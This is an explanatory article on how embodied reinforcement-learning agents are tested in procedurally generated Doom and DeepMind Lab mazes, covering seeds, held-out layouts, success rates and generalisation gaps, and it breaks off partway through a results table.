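# Evaluating embodied agents in procedurally generated 3D environments: held-out layouts and success rates

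## How a generated environment is made, split and scored

An embodied agent is a program that perceives a space from a position inside it and acts by moving through it. The space may be real, as for a household robot, or simulated, as for a character in a first-person video game. Researchers who train agents in simulation need to know whether an agent has learned a skill, such as finding its way, or only one particular place. To test this, they usually use procedural generation, in which a program called the generator uses random numbers and a set of rules to produce any number of versions of the environment. Each version has its own layout of walls, rooms, doors and objects. The researchers train the agent on some layouts, test it on others, and report how often it succeeds.

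A maze with an exit is about the simplest generated environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning on a Budget* (Beeching, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) introduces one called Labyrinth, built on ViZDoom, a research version of the shooter game Doom. The agent sees the maze from eye level in an image 64 pixels high and 112 wide. It can move forward or backward and turn left or right, and it has 2,100 steps to find the exit.

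Agents of this kind mostly learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical score. At each step the agent receives an observation (here the image), picks an action, and gets a numerical reward from the environment. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, in these agents a neural network. An episode is one attempt, from the start to the exit or the time limit, and its return is the total reward. Training adjusts the network to increase returns. Since the agent never sees the whole maze at once, Beeching and colleagues also gave the network a memory that carries information from one step to the next.

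Labyrinth gives a reward of +1 for reaching the exit and subtracts 0.0001 per step. An agent that gets out after 500 steps has a return of 0.95, and one that never gets out has a return of −0.21. These returns depend on reward values the designer chose. *Maze*, a small first-person environment from Farama, which publishes open-source training environments, gives 0 for failure and between 0.8 and 1 for success, so the same behaviour would earn a different return there. The success rate is easier to interpret. It is the share of test episodes in which the agent meets a stated condition, here reaching the exit in time. An agent that gets out of 52 mazes in 64 has a success rate of 81%. This figure ignores how much the agent wandered on the way, which a later measure, success weighted by path length (SPL), takes into account.

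### From a seed to a maze

A computer's "random" numbers come from a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so if the generator bases all its choices on that sequence, seed 7 will produce the same maze every time. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built their test games this way, with 2³² (about four billion) possible seeds.

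Beeching and colleagues carved their mazes by depth-first search. The method starts from a grid in which every cell has four walls. Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues (2025), in *maze-dataset*, describe a software library that includes it, and the library's documentation, maze-dataset's *maze_dataset.generation.generators*, sets out the steps, roughly as follows:

1. Choose a first cell, mark it as visited and put it on a stack, a pile from which the last item added comes off first.
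2. Take the top cell off the stack. If it has unvisited neighbours, put it back, choose one of them at random, knock out the wall between the two, mark the neighbour as visited and put it on top.
3. If it has none, leave it off the stack. The cell below it is now on top, so the generator backs up along its own corridor.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the stack is empty.

In a grid of nine cells, lettered A to I, the numbers from seed 7 might start the generator at A and then send it to B, E, F and C. C is a dead end because the generator has already visited both of its neighbours. The generator then returns to F, moves to the unvisited cell I, and continues through H, G and D.

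```
+---+---+---+
| A   B | C |
+---+   +   +
| D | E   F |
+   +---+   +
| G   H   I |
+---+---+---+
```

The generator has opened eight of the twelve inner walls, and exactly one route now joins any two cells. Depth-first search tends to make that route long because it extends a path until it gets stuck. If the start is at A and the exit is at D, the route takes seven moves, even though the two cells share a wall. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example of a 5×5 maze whose start and end are also adjacent, with a path of 15 moves between them.

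Beeching and colleagues then removed 40% of the walls at random, which adds loops. Removing the wall between D and E, for example, shortens the walk from A to D from seven moves to three. An agent with no memory will eventually pass through every cell of a maze without loops by always following the wall on its left, but in a maze with loops it can end up circling one block forever.

Other generators produce mazes with different typical features. Cobbe and colleagues made a maze game, RandomMazes, with Kruskal's algorithm, which goes through the walls in random order and removes one only if the cells on either side are not yet connected. This tends to create many short dead ends. *Maze Environment*, from the AI company InstaDeep, uses recursive division, which splits an open space with a wall, leaves a gap in it, and does the same to each half, so long straight walls run across the maze. "A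 random 10×10 maze" is therefore an incomplete description, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues say that recording the generating algorithm is essential for studying what happens when test mazes differ from training mazes.

A generator can vary more than the walls. In *MazeExplorer*, Harries, Lee and colleagues offer a Doom maze in which the agent collects keys, with settings for the maze's size and density, the starting position, the number and position of the keys, and the textures on walls, floor and ceiling. The two standard learning algorithms they tried could not learn even a single fixed map when its textures changed from episode to episode. In *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) used DeepMind Lab, another first-person simulator, and randomised the start, the goal and the map in five stages, from all three fixed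 to all three random.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes environments that let the researcher control these settings from those that let the researcher choose only a seed. Because a seed fixes all the settings at once, a researcher who can choose only seeds can vary the number of training layouts but little else, and cannot easily test whether a particular factor, such as size, causes an agent to fail.

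In this literature, "seed" can also refer to a training run. A neural network begins with random weights, so training twice on the same mazes produces two different agents. When Beeching and colleagues report results over "3 seeds", they mean three complete training runs, each starting from different random weights. On mazes of 13×13 cells, those runs averaged 79.8% success on new mazes, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. In their main experiment, Cobbe and colleagues drew a new set of training levels for each run, so the spread in their results reflects random variation in both the weights and the levels. In another comparison, they used the same 500 levels throughout.

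### Training layouts and held-out layouts

For each version of Labyrinth, Beeching and colleagues generated 256 mazes for training and another 64, the held-out set, for testing only. This kind of split is common enough that *NavDoom*, by agiantwhale, the generator behind MazeExplorer, has a setting for it. By default, 80% of the maps go into training.

Different seeds can produce the same maze. A 3×3 grid allows only 192 mazes without loops, so splitting the seeds of 1,000 such mazes between training and test sets would put some of the same mazes in both. The number of possible mazes grows so fast with grid size that this problem disappears at ordinary sizes, but very small grids are worth checking for duplicates.

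An agent trained on a finite list of layouts sees each one many times. Each Labyrinth agent trained on 200 million observations, with at most 2,100 steps per episode, which works out to at least 370 visits to each of the 256 mazes. Alternatively, the generator can make a new layout for every episode, as InstaDeep's maze does by default. Cobbe and colleagues tried both approaches in RandomMazes, where the agent sees a small patch of the maze from above. Agents with 1,000 training mazes scored 92 out of 100 on those mazes and 68 on new ones, while agents with an endless supply scored about 99 on both training and new mazes. Similar scores are expected with an endless supply, since nearly every training episode already takes place in an unfamiliar maze.

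The difference between 92 and 68 is the generalisation gap. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines it for a policy π as

gap(π) = average return on training layouts − average return on test layouts,

and the same subtraction works for success rates. In Labyrinth at 11×11 the rates were 95.2% and 90.1%, a gap of about five points.

A small gap between training and held-out scores is a good sign only if the scores are high, because an agent that moves at random does equally badly on both. In another of Beeching and colleagues' tasks, where the agent had to collect eight items in a fixed order, it did almost equally badly on both, scoring 0.084 on training mazes and 0.083 on held-out ones. An agent that solves the task scores close to 1. The survey therefore recommends the test score as the main result, with the gap as a supplement.

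The test layouts themselves can come from two places. In a same-distribution test they come from the same generator with the same settings as in training, and only the seeds are new. In a shifted test the researchers change something on purpose, such as the size of the maze, its appearance or the generator itself. With an invented agent, the terms look like this:

| Term | Invented numbers |
|---|---|
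| Held-out set | Of 300 mazes of 10×10 cells, the agent trains on 200 and never meets the other 100 |
| Same-distribution test | It escapes from 70 of those 100 mazes, a success rate of 70% |
| Generalisation gap | It escapes from 190 of its 200 training mazes, or 95%; 95 − 70 = 25 points |
| Shifted test | It escapes from 40 of 100 mazes of 20×20 cells, a success rate of 40% |

Apart from chance, the one likely cause of the fall from 95% to 70% is that the agent learned things that hold only in its 200 mazes. The further fall to 40% is harder to interpret because bigger mazes are harder for any agent, so a shifted score needs a baseline that shows how much harder they are. Harries and colleagues measured this with an untrained agent that acted at random. It picked up an average of 2.32 of nine keys in 10×10 mazes and 0.60 in 20×20 mazes.

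An agent can still succeed when the test environments are larger than the ones it trained on. *Teaching a Machine to Read Maps with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an agent that trained on 100 DeepMind Lab mazes of up to 13×13 cells and was tested on 900 mazes of up to 21×21. Even in the largest mazes, it found more than 90% of its targets within 4,500 steps. But the agent was given a map of each maze, so it had much less searching to do.

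### Why a memorised route can earn full marks

In the earlier nine-cell maze, before any extra wall was added, the start is at A and the exit is at D. One agent has learned to explore. It looks around, tries C, finds a dead end, turns back and eventually reaches D. Another has learned only a fixed series of moves through B, E, F, I, H and G. Both reach the exit, but the second gets there sooner and so has the higher return. Training therefore favours the memorised route as long as the maze stays the same, but in a new maze those moves run into a wall. Adding more training mazes doesn't rule out memorisation, because an agent with some memory can recognise the maze from the first few views and follow the route that worked there before.

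Harries and colleagues trained an agent on one 10×10 map with nine keys, always in the same places, until it had mastered the map. It then averaged 5.26 keys on new maps of the same size and 1.89 on 20×20 maps. Both averages were more than double the untrained agent's, so it had learned something besides the route. The runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 2.59 keys on the smaller maps. Training on ten maps instead of one, with everything else still fixed, raised the averages to 8.18 keys on the 10×10 maps and 4.20 on the 20×20 maps.

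*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) gives the clearest evidence that agents can memorise on a large scale. Its mazes are flat grids containing good and bad objects, and the best possible return is always 2.1. On the simplest kind of maze, agents with a standard image-processing network reached 2.1 in training whether they had 10 mazes or 10,000, so training scores did not distinguish the two groups. On new mazes, the agents trained on 10 mazes averaged −0.1, while those trained on 10,000 averaged 2.1.

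The researchers then removed any general rule the agents could learn about which objects to collect. In each training maze, they flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability one half. The maze's seed fixed the outcome, so an object with a positive reward in one maze could have a negative reward in another. A high training score could therefore only mean that the agent had memorized individual mazes. With 1,000 such mazes, agents still reached 2.0 in training, but only about −0.1 on new mazes.

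Starting an agent at a random position does not always reveal that it has memorised its training mazes, even though a memorised series of moves works from one place only. Zhang and colleagues took agents that had failed on new mazes and put them back into their training mazes at random positions. In a separate test, they made the environment repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. Scores stayed high in both tests and when they combined the two, so the agents had stored something more robust than a list of moves.

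## 2016 to 2018: Doom and DeepMind Lab agents tested where they trained

In most early experiments with first-person agents, researchers scored the agent in the same place where it had trained, so they could not have told whether it had memorised its maze. They were still trying to find out whether the available learning methods could train an agent to play a first-person 3D game from the screen image alone at all, which almost nobody had done before 2016.

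### One Doom map, thousands of episodes

*ViZDoom* (Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2016) turned the 1993 shooter Doom into a platform for such experiments. The agent receives the screen buffer, the grid of coloured pixels normally sent to a monitor, and responds with key presses. The game can wait for each response. On one processor core, it can draw nearly 7,000 small images per second, compared with 35 in ordinary play, so a minute of Doom takes about a third of a second.

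Users can also write their own scenarios, each consisting of a map, a set of rewards and the conditions that end an episode. According to *MazeExplorer*, researchers typically built their maps with scripts or in visual editors that Doom's fans had already made, and this took a lot of time. That may be partly why the two scenarios in the ViZDoom paper had one map each.

In the simpler scenario, the agent stands in a rectangular room opposite a motionless monster and can step left, step right or shoot. It earns 101 points for killing the monster and loses 1 for each action and 5 for each miss. The best agent averaged 82.2 points over 10,000 test episodes. The harder scenario is a maze whose acid floor slowly drains the agent's health, so it has to keep finding medical kits while avoiding poison vials. It gets a point for every tick of the game clock that it survives, up to 2,100. An agent that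 stands still scores 284, and the trained agent averaged about 1,300 by the end of training.

The monster's position, the items and the starting point in the maze varied at random, so a fixed list of moves would have failed, but the walls never changed. Running 10,000 episodes gives a very precise average for that one room, but no information about any other room. Kempka and colleagues watched their maze agent back out of dead ends. It may have learned what a dead end looks like or where the dead ends in this maze were, and its score would be the same either way. Random starting points don't rule out memorisation, since Zhang and colleagues' agents kept their high scores from new positions in mazes they had memorised.

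### Deathmatches on unfamiliar maps

A few Doom researchers did test on new maps. Lample and Chaplot (2016), in *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built Arnold, an agent for deathmatches, in which players try to kill one another as often as possible. Arnold uses one neural network to explore the map and collect items when no enemy is in view, and another to aim and shoot when an enemy appears. During training, the game engine also labeled each image as containing an enemy or not, but in testing Arnold had only the images.

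Lample and Chaplot trained Arnold on ten maps and tested it on three others. They also randomised the textures of the training maps, which they found helped it generalise. It then played against Doom's built-in bots for 15 minutes on each map, with these average results:

| Average per map | 10 training maps | 3 test maps |
|---|---|---|
| Kills | 66.8 | 43.0 |
| Deaths | 14.6 | 6.0 |
| Kills per death | 4.58 | 6.94 |
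| Items collected | 92.2 | 94.7 |

Arnold made about a third fewer kills on the test maps, but its ratio of kills to deaths was better there, at 6.94 compared with 4.58 on the training maps. Lample and Chaplot point out that the maps all look very different, and that the test maps have fewer stairs and changes of height, which Arnold handled badly because it had never learned to look up or down. If that is right, the generalisation gap in this ratio is close to meaningless. It is negative, probably more because of the staircases than because of anything Arnold learned. A generator with fixed settings would have made the training and test maps equally hard on average, but nothing ensures that with thirteen individual maps.

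Comparing Arnold with and without its exploring network on the same three test maps avoids this problem. Arnold made 43.0 kills and collected 94.7 items with the network, compared with 32.0 and 62.3 without it. So what the network learned about exploring was useful on maps it had not been trained on.

Lample and Chaplot also compared Arnold with 20 human players. In three-minute games against the built-in bots, Arnold averaged 27.6 kills and 5.0 deaths, and the humans averaged 12.6 and 8.3. But these games took place on the one map where this version of Arnold had trained, so the result may not carry over to a new map.

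*ViZDoom Competitions* (Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski, 2018) describes the 2016 and 2017 contests, in which research teams submitted bots that fought each other. One track used a map that the teams knew in advance. The other used maps they had never seen: three in 2016, which the organisers made themselves, and five in 2017. A bot's score was its frags, meaning kills minus suicides.

In 2016 Arnold came second in both tracks, with 413 frags on the known map and 164 on the unknown ones. A bot called TUHO fell from 312 to 51, and another, 5vision, from 142 to 12. On the known map every bot started with a rocket launcher in tight corridors, while on the unknown maps it started with a pistol in much more open space. This made kills rarer for everyone, so these falls are not generalisation gaps either.

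The gap between the bots is more informative. TUHO had three quarters of Arnold's frags on the known map and less than a third on the unknown ones. TUHO had trained on only four maps, whereas Arnold had trained on a set of maps that its makers built for the purpose. IntelAct, which won on the unknown maps, had also trained on multiple maps. These bots differed in too many other ways to show that variety in training made the difference, though later experiments with generated mazes support that idea. Arnold, for instance, was hard-coded to crouch all the time, which let it avoid many of the other bots' shots.

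In 2017 the organisers disabled crouching and drew the five unknown maps at random from collections totalling 88 maps, which is closer to how a held-out set works. Arnold's successor won with 275 frags, two more than the runner-up, and the weakest of the seven bots had 62. This time the organisers also recorded the share of a bot's shots fired with another player in view, which is close to 100% for humans. Six teams entered both tracks, and for four of them the share was lower on the unknown maps. One bot, Turmio, had an opponent in view for 56.5% of its shots on the known map and 37.0% on the unknown ones. Its share on individual unknown maps ranged from 8% to 76%. Wydmuch and colleagues noticed that particular textures made some bots fire wildly at the walls. When results differ this much between maps, an average over five maps depends heavily on which five were drawn.

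One of the organisers could still beat every bot by a wide margin. This can be consistent with Lample and Chaplot's result against humans, which was averaged over 20 players on a map that Arnold knew, whereas the organisers were describing one experienced player, particularly on unknown maps.

For 2018 the organisers replaced the deathmatch on known maps with the task of finishing randomly generated single-player levels. Wydmuch and colleagues acknowledge that scenarios with a lot of randomised geometry can take more work in ViZDoom than in rival platforms such as DeepMind Lab.

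### Which DeepMind Lab mazes change

DeepMind released DeepMind Lab in December 2016 and built it on another shooter, Quake III Arena. The agent's body is a floating orb with a camera that can turn in any direction (DeepMind, 2016). DeepMind Lab runs more slowly than ViZDoom, at up to about 1,000 small images per second with a graphics card, but its scenes are more detailed and its levels are easier to generate from code. A designer can specify a level in a plain text file, with an asterisk for each piece of wall.

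In Beattie, Leibo and colleagues (2016), in *DeepMind Lab*, the navigation levels come in three kinds, and a later collection of tasks added more mazes of the third kind:

| Level | Stays the same | Changes every episode |
|---|---|---|
| Static maze | Walls and goal | Starting point |
| Random-goal maze | Walls | Starting point and goal |
| Random maze | Only the generator's rules | The whole maze |
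| "Explore" tasks in DMLab-30 | Only the generator's rules | The whole maze, the starting point, and the goals or objects |

Memorising the walls is a legitimate strategy in the static and random-goal mazes. Beattie and colleagues write that the best strategy in a random-goal maze is to find the goal once, then use long-term knowledge of the layout to return to it from anywhere. Memory also helps in a random maze, but only memory of what the agent has seen in the current episode. The agent has three minutes to explore an unfamiliar maze, learn its layout and return to the goal as many times as it can. High returns in static and random mazes are therefore evidence of different abilities, even though the two levels look much the same on screen.

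DeepMind followed this in February 2018 with DMLab-30, a suite of 30 tasks with the same controls and kind of observation, so one agent can attempt them all. DeepMind (2018) describes tasks that range from following written commands to foraging for mushrooms, in settings that include mountains and right-angled mazes. The tasks differ a good deal in what they keep fixed, although researchers have often treated the suite's average score as a single measure of ability.

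Eight of them are the "explore" tasks. *Discovery of Options via Meta-Learned Subgoals* (2021) confirms that the generator draws a new maze for every episode of these tasks, and *Mix&Match* (2018) reports that the visual theme also changes in at least one of them. Of the three mushroom tasks, one has a fixed large map and two have varying maps. According to Google DeepMind's release notes for the platform, *Releases* (2020), the generator for the two "skymaze" tasks has been limited to 100,000 distinct levels since May 2018 so that the software can store them instead of rebuilding them each time.

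Only two of the 30 tasks have separate training and test versions. One task has the agent collect good objects, and the other requires it to exploit delayed effects. Levels with fixed maps and levels with generated maps both stayed in use for years afterwards. *A Generalist Agent* (2022) reports that the agent Gato learned from 18 levels with generated maps and nearly all of 237 handmade levels with fixed maps.

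Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) reported the first large result on the suite in *IMPALA*. They trained a single network on all 30 tasks, then ran it for 500 episodes on each, using the test versions of the two tasks that have them. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a human 100, the network averaged 49.4, compared with 23.8 for an older method. Its scores on the two tasks with test versions work out to about 58 and 3. These contribute only 2 of the 49.4 points, so the average almost entirely reflects performance on tasks with no separate test version.

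Espeholt and colleagues also trained 30 specialists, one for each task. On the fixed mushroom map, the specialist scored 34.7 points, close to the human score of 36.9, while the all-purpose network scored 12.2. On a mushroom task with varying maps, the specialist's lead was much smaller, at 36.1 to 29.0. Memorisation of the fixed map would explain this pattern, but the two tasks differ in other ways too, so the scores alone are not enough to establish it.

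### Scores from an endless supply of mazes

If an agent trains for a million episodes in one of the "explore" tasks and a researcher reports its average return over the last thousand, the agent was almost certainly seeing each of those thousand mazes for the first time. It could not have earned the score by recalling routes from earlier episodes, as it could in a static maze. In this respect the training score resembles a test score on new mazes from the same distribution. Cobbe and colleagues found almost no difference between training and test scores when their agents had unlimited training mazes.

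The average still falls short of a separate test, partly because the agent keeps learning throughout those thousand episodes, so the average covers a series of slightly different agents. Researchers can avoid this by freezing the network and running it on newly generated mazes. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) did this for 500 episodes on every DMLab-30 level, a large number chosen because returns in DeepMind Lab vary so much between episodes.

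Freezing the network does not guarantee that the test mazes are new, because nobody has kept any out of training. This hardly matters with an ordinary maze generator, but it matters with the skymazes because there are only 100,000 levels, and an agent that played a million episodes would meet each one about ten times. There is also no shared list of test mazes, so when two laboratories compare their agents, one may have drawn easier mazes by chance.

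Scores are also less reliable when researchers use them to choose between agents. Espeholt and colleagues trained their best agent in a population of 24 and used the benchmark average to decide which agents' settings to carry forward. The top agent in such a population is likely to owe a little of its score to luck. A final test on new mazes removes most of this luck, provided that the researchers choose the agent before they see the result.

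Even if an agent stopped learning before the test and every test maze was guaranteed to be new, the mazes would come from the same generator, with the same corridor widths and wall textures as in training. The agent could score well on them and still fail in a maze that looks different. DeepMind later added some support for stricter tests. In February 2019 it introduced a setting that marks certain levels as off limits for training, and by the end of 2020 the platform included separate versions of a maze task for training and held-out testing, according to Google DeepMind.

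### Nine hundred mazes, with a map in hand

One group did build a large separate test in DeepMind Lab during this period. The map-reading agent of *Teaching a Machine to Read Maps with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, from ETH Zurich, attempted each of its 900 test mazes once, with these results by size:

| Maze size in cells | Training mazes | Test mazes | Exits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5, 7×7, 9×9 | 20 of each size | 100 of each size | 100% |
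| 11×11, 13×13 | 20 of each size | 100 of each size | 99% |
| 15×15 | None | 100 | 98% |
| 17×17, 19×19 | None | 100 of each size | 93% |
| 21×21 | None | 100 | 91% |

The mazes in the first two rows come from the same distribution as the training mazes, and those in the other three are larger. The agent found 498 of 500 exits in the familiar sizes and 375 of 400 in the larger ones. Because the outermost cells are always wall, the largest test mazes have about three times as much space to move in as the largest training mazes. The 5×5 mazes have only nine usable cells, so some in the test set may repeat training mazes, but the result does not depend on these mazes.

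The time limit of 4,500 steps in testing was generous, since the agent had to average fewer than 220 steps on 13×13 mazes to complete its training. The researchers did not run an agent without a map, so it is hard to know how many exits an agent would find in that time by wandering.

The map shows all the walls and marks the exit with an X, but it doesn't show the agent's position. The agent therefore has to work out where it is and then follow a route, rather than search for the exit as it would in Labyrinth or a DeepMind Lab random maze.

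The agent does this work with four modules. The first turns the current view into a small sketch of the nearby walls. The second joins these sketches as the agent moves, compares the result with the map and estimates the probability of being at each location. A rough compass helps with the matching. The third module finds the exit on the map and plans a route there, and the fourth chooses the movements. During training, the agent also learns from its true position, which a robot might get from GPS.

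The researchers programmed the planning step by hand as an ordinary shortest-path calculation, which works the same way in a maze of any size. This probably explains much of the agent's success in large mazes, because it never had to learn how to plan a long route. It had to learn to recognise walls and match them to a map, though, and it did this well enough in places it had never seen. It lost the most time locating itself. A comparison agent that always knew its position and the best direction needed far fewer steps, mainly because it didn't have to keep turning to look around.

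The 91% success rate is good evidence that map reading carried over to bigger mazes, but it isn't comparable to the success rate of an agent that explores without a map, even in mazes of the same size.

### What researchers took a good score to show

Most researchers who tested agents where they had trained did not claim more than their experiments could support. Kempka and colleagues concluded that learning from first-person images was feasible. Espeholt and colleagues used DMLab-30 to argue that their method learned faster than its rivals and that practice on one task helped with others, since the single network scored 49.4 while the specialists averaged 44.5. Training scores are reasonable evidence for these claims about how well a method learns. Lample and Chaplot did claim that their agent generalised to unknown maps, but they had tested it on three of them.

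Problems arose when readers took a high score in a fixed maze as a sign that an agent could navigate. *Teaching a Machine to Read Maps* notes that its agent always started in a newly sampled maze, whereas the agents in two prominent DeepMind papers of 2016 stayed in the same one. By December 2018, Cobbe and colleagues had written that training and testing in the same environments was customary in reinforcement learning and offered "relatively little insight" into generalisation. In 2019, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* reported that agents trained on a fixed sequence of game levels gave an "illusion of meaningful progress" that disappeared when the levels came at random.

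## 2018 to 2019: Tests on unseen mazes and the number of training mazes

An agent may do well in new mazes because it searches well, so you can't tell from its success rate whether it also remembers what it has seen of a new maze and uses this to find its way back. In 2018 Dhiman and colleagues designed an experiment to measure the two abilities separately. They generated 1,100 DeepMind Lab mazes by depth-first search, trained agents on up to 1,000 of them and kept the other 100 for testing.

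### Finding the goal a second time

In each episode, the agent has 1,200 steps to reach a goal as many times as it can. Each time it reaches the goal, it earns 10 points and restarts, either at the same starting point or elsewhere, depending on the experiment. The maze and the goal's location stay the same throughout the episode. Scattered apples worth 1 point each encourage the agent to explore early in training. An agent that remembers the maze needs to search for the goal only once per episode, instead of after every restart.

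The latency ratio compares these searches. Dhiman and colleagues took it from a 2017 paper by Piotr Mirowski and colleagues at DeepMind. If the agent reaches the goal N times in an episode, at steps τ₁, τ₂ and so on up to τ_N, then

latency ratio = τ₁ ÷ [(τ_N − τ₁) / (N − 1)],

which is the time to the first find divided by the average time to each later one. An agent that reaches the goal at steps 400, 500, 620 and 700 needed 400 steps the first time and 100 on average after that, so its ratio is 4. A ratio near 1 means that having found the goal once did not help.

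Their other measure, distance inefficiency, covers only the part of the episode after the agent first finds the goal. It divides the distance the agent travelled from then on by the total length of the shortest routes from its restarting points to the goal. An agent that travels 90 metres when the shortest routes total 60 has an inefficiency of 1.5, and a perfect agent has 1. SPL, which other researchers proposed the same year, makes a similar comparison but also accounts for failures.

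An average latency ratio a little above 1 is weak evidence of memory, because the average can exceed 1 even when later searches are no faster overall. Suppose an agent with no memory takes 100 steps to find the goal and 300 to find it again, and in the next episode the times are reversed. The two ratios are 1/3 and 3, which average 1.67.

Dhiman and colleagues ran the experiment in five stages, using a network with a memory and ten mazes for the comparison:

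| Start | Goal | Maze | Latency ratio | Distance inefficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Near 1, as expected | Near 1 |
| Random | Fixed | Fixed | Near 1, as expected | Near 1 |
| Fixed | Random | Fixed | Above 1 | Above 1 |
| Random | Random | Fixed | Above 1 | Above 1 |
| Random | Random | Random | Near 1 | Well above 1 |

In the first two stages, the agent has learned the goal's location in training, so it reaches the goal as quickly the first time as it does later. In the next two, it has learned the walls but has to find the goal, and it returns faster than it first arrived, though not by the shortest route. When the maze also changes between episodes, it no longer returns faster.

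Dhiman and colleagues describe the last result as a failure to transfer to unseen maps, but unfamiliar mazes can't be the whole cause. For the table's bottom row, they trained agents on 1,000 mazes and tested them on ten of those same mazes, and even there the agents made no use of a remembered goal. The agents had apparently learned neither to memorise 1,000 mazes nor to map a maze as they moved through it. On the 100 held-out mazes, the two measures again showed no sign of map use.

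The reward on held-out mazes still rose when the number of training mazes went from 10 to 100, then stayed about the same at 500 and 1,000. Dhiman and colleagues suggest that the agents learned an "average-exploration" strategy, for which 100 mazes already offered enough variety. This would also explain why the reward rose while the ratio stayed at 1. An agent that keeps moving, turns back early from dead ends and heads for the goal once it is in view will find the goal sooner every time, so the first search and the later ones speed up together. The scores varied a lot, however, so a modest improvement between 100 and 1,000 mazes could have gone unnoticed.

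Two very simple maps, each with only a shorter and a longer route to the goal, gave further evidence. On both, an agent trained on 1,000 mazes chose the shorter route at a rate indistinguishable from chance. On a square loop, it took the shorter route 50.4% of the time, because it set off in whatever direction it was facing. On the other map, where the choice doesn't depend on the direction the agent faces at the start, the figure was 42.6%, with a standard deviation of 35.1 points.

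### A recording of the maze before the test

Agents in the DeepMind Lab experiment had to explore and remember at the same time. Savinov, Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2018), in *Semi-Parametric Topological Memory for Navigation*, removed the need to explore. Before each test in a new Doom maze, they gave the agent a recording of a person wandering aimlessly around the maze for about five minutes (10,500 steps). The recording contained the images but not the person's key presses. The agent then started from a new position with a picture of the goal and had 5,000 steps (about 2.4 minutes) to get there.

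The researchers trained on 400 versions of a single layout, each with different textures and goal positions. They used three more mazes for validation and seven for testing. Validation mazes let researchers choose an agent's settings without tuning it to the test mazes. In each test maze, they ran every combination of four starting points and four goals six times, for a total of 96 trials per maze.

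Their agent turns the recording into a graph of stored images. It keeps every fourth image and links each one to the next. It also adds shortcuts by linking images from different moments if a neural network classifies them as showing nearly the same place. In a trial, the agent finds the stored images that best match its current view and the goal, and a standard algorithm computes the shortest path between them. A second neural network then steers towards an image a little further along that path. Both networks learned from an agent moving at random in the training maze. The first learned to tell whether two images were at most 20 steps apart, and the second to predict the first action the agent had taken on the way from one image to the other.

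Savinov and colleagues compared it with four agents trained by reinforcement learning:

| Agent | Average success rate in seven test mazes | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Graph of remembered images | 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Recurrent memory, no goal picture | 33.9% | 18%, 53% |
| No memory, goal picture | 24.9% | 18%, 30% |
| No memory, no goal picture | 24.7% | 20%, 32% |
| Recurrent memory, goal picture | 22% | 4%, 34% |

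The best of the four agents had no information about the goal. It reached the goal within 5,000 steps in about a third of the trials just by moving around. Savinov and colleagues think that ordinary recurrent memory, which compresses everything into a fixed set of numbers, cannot retain a recording of 10,000 steps. They also found that the large reward for reaching the goal made training unstable. Mirowski and colleagues had reported much better results for a similar agent, but they had tested it in the maze where it trained.

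The graph agent needed only one training layout to get a perfect score in seven others because it never had to learn to use a map, which Dhiman and colleagues' agents had failed to do even with 1,000 layouts. Its networks only learned to compare views and move over short distances, and those skills are much the same in any maze with similar walls. The layout came from the recording and the route from an algorithm, as with the map-reading agent from ETH Zurich.

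Changing the appearance of the walls did hurt performance. With mostly uniform wall textures, success in three of the test mazes was 98%, 76% and 75%, even after the networks were retrained on similar walls. Replacing the human recording with exploration by the reinforcement-learning agents had less effect. Success in the same three mazes was then 94%, 93% and 91%, though this replacement was possible only in simple mazes where those agents could find every goal.

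### From 16 mazes to 1,024

Most agents of this period had no recording and no built-in map, so they had to learn everything from rewards in their training mazes. Beeching and colleagues tested how many mazes this takes in Labyrinth, their Doom maze with an exit. They trained agents on 16, 64, 256 or 1,024 mazes, with three runs for each number, and tested them all on 64 held-out mazes.

Agents trained on 16 or 64 mazes soon overfitted, and their return on held-out mazes rose at first and then fell as training continued. The return levelled off at about the same value with 256 training mazes as with 1,024. Beeching and colleagues concluded that 256 mazes were sufficient, so their main experiments used 256 mazes for training and held out 64.

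Early in training, an agent gains most from habits that help in any maze, such as not turning in circles. Later gains come from memorising routes, which can displace those habits and cause the fall. If these runs were as long as those in the main experiments, an agent trained on 16 mazes would have visited each at least 5,900 times, while one trained on 1,024 could have visited each as few as 93 times.

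The main experiments included a harder task, Find and return, in which the agent has to locate an object and bring itself back to where it started. The success rates, in per cent, were as follows:

| Maze size | Labyrinth, training | Labyrinth, held-out | Find and return, training | Find and return, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 98.7 | 95.1 |
| 9×9 | 98.1 | 97.4 | 87.0 | 81.6 |
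| 11×11 | 95.2 | 90.1 | 70.9 | 64.0 |
| 13×13 | 84.1 | 79.8 | 57.7 | 52.9 |

In the smallest mazes, the generalisation gap was 0.3 points in Labyrinth and 3.6 in Find and return. Beeching and colleagues had chosen 256 training mazes based on Labyrinth alone, and that number was probably less adequate for Find and return, which depends on remembering the way back. In both tasks the gap was a little smaller at 13×13 than at 11×11, probably because training ended before the agents had mastered the hardest versions, so they had learned less that was specific to their training mazes. The differences between sizes are rough, since a success rate from 64 test mazes can be off by several points.

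### One map or ten

Harries and colleagues worked with far fewer layouts in MazeExplorer, their Doom maze with nine keys. They trained agents on one map or ten, with the starting point either fixed or random and the keys either fixed or random. The eight combinations, each with three training runs, show how far other kinds of variety can stand in for new layouts. These are the average numbers of keys collected on six unseen maps, three of each size:

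| Training maps | Start | Keys | 10×10 test maps | 20×20 test maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | – | – | 2.32 | 0.60 |
| 1 | Fixed | Fixed | 5.26 | 1.89 |
| 1 | Fixed | Random | 7.49 | 2.76 |
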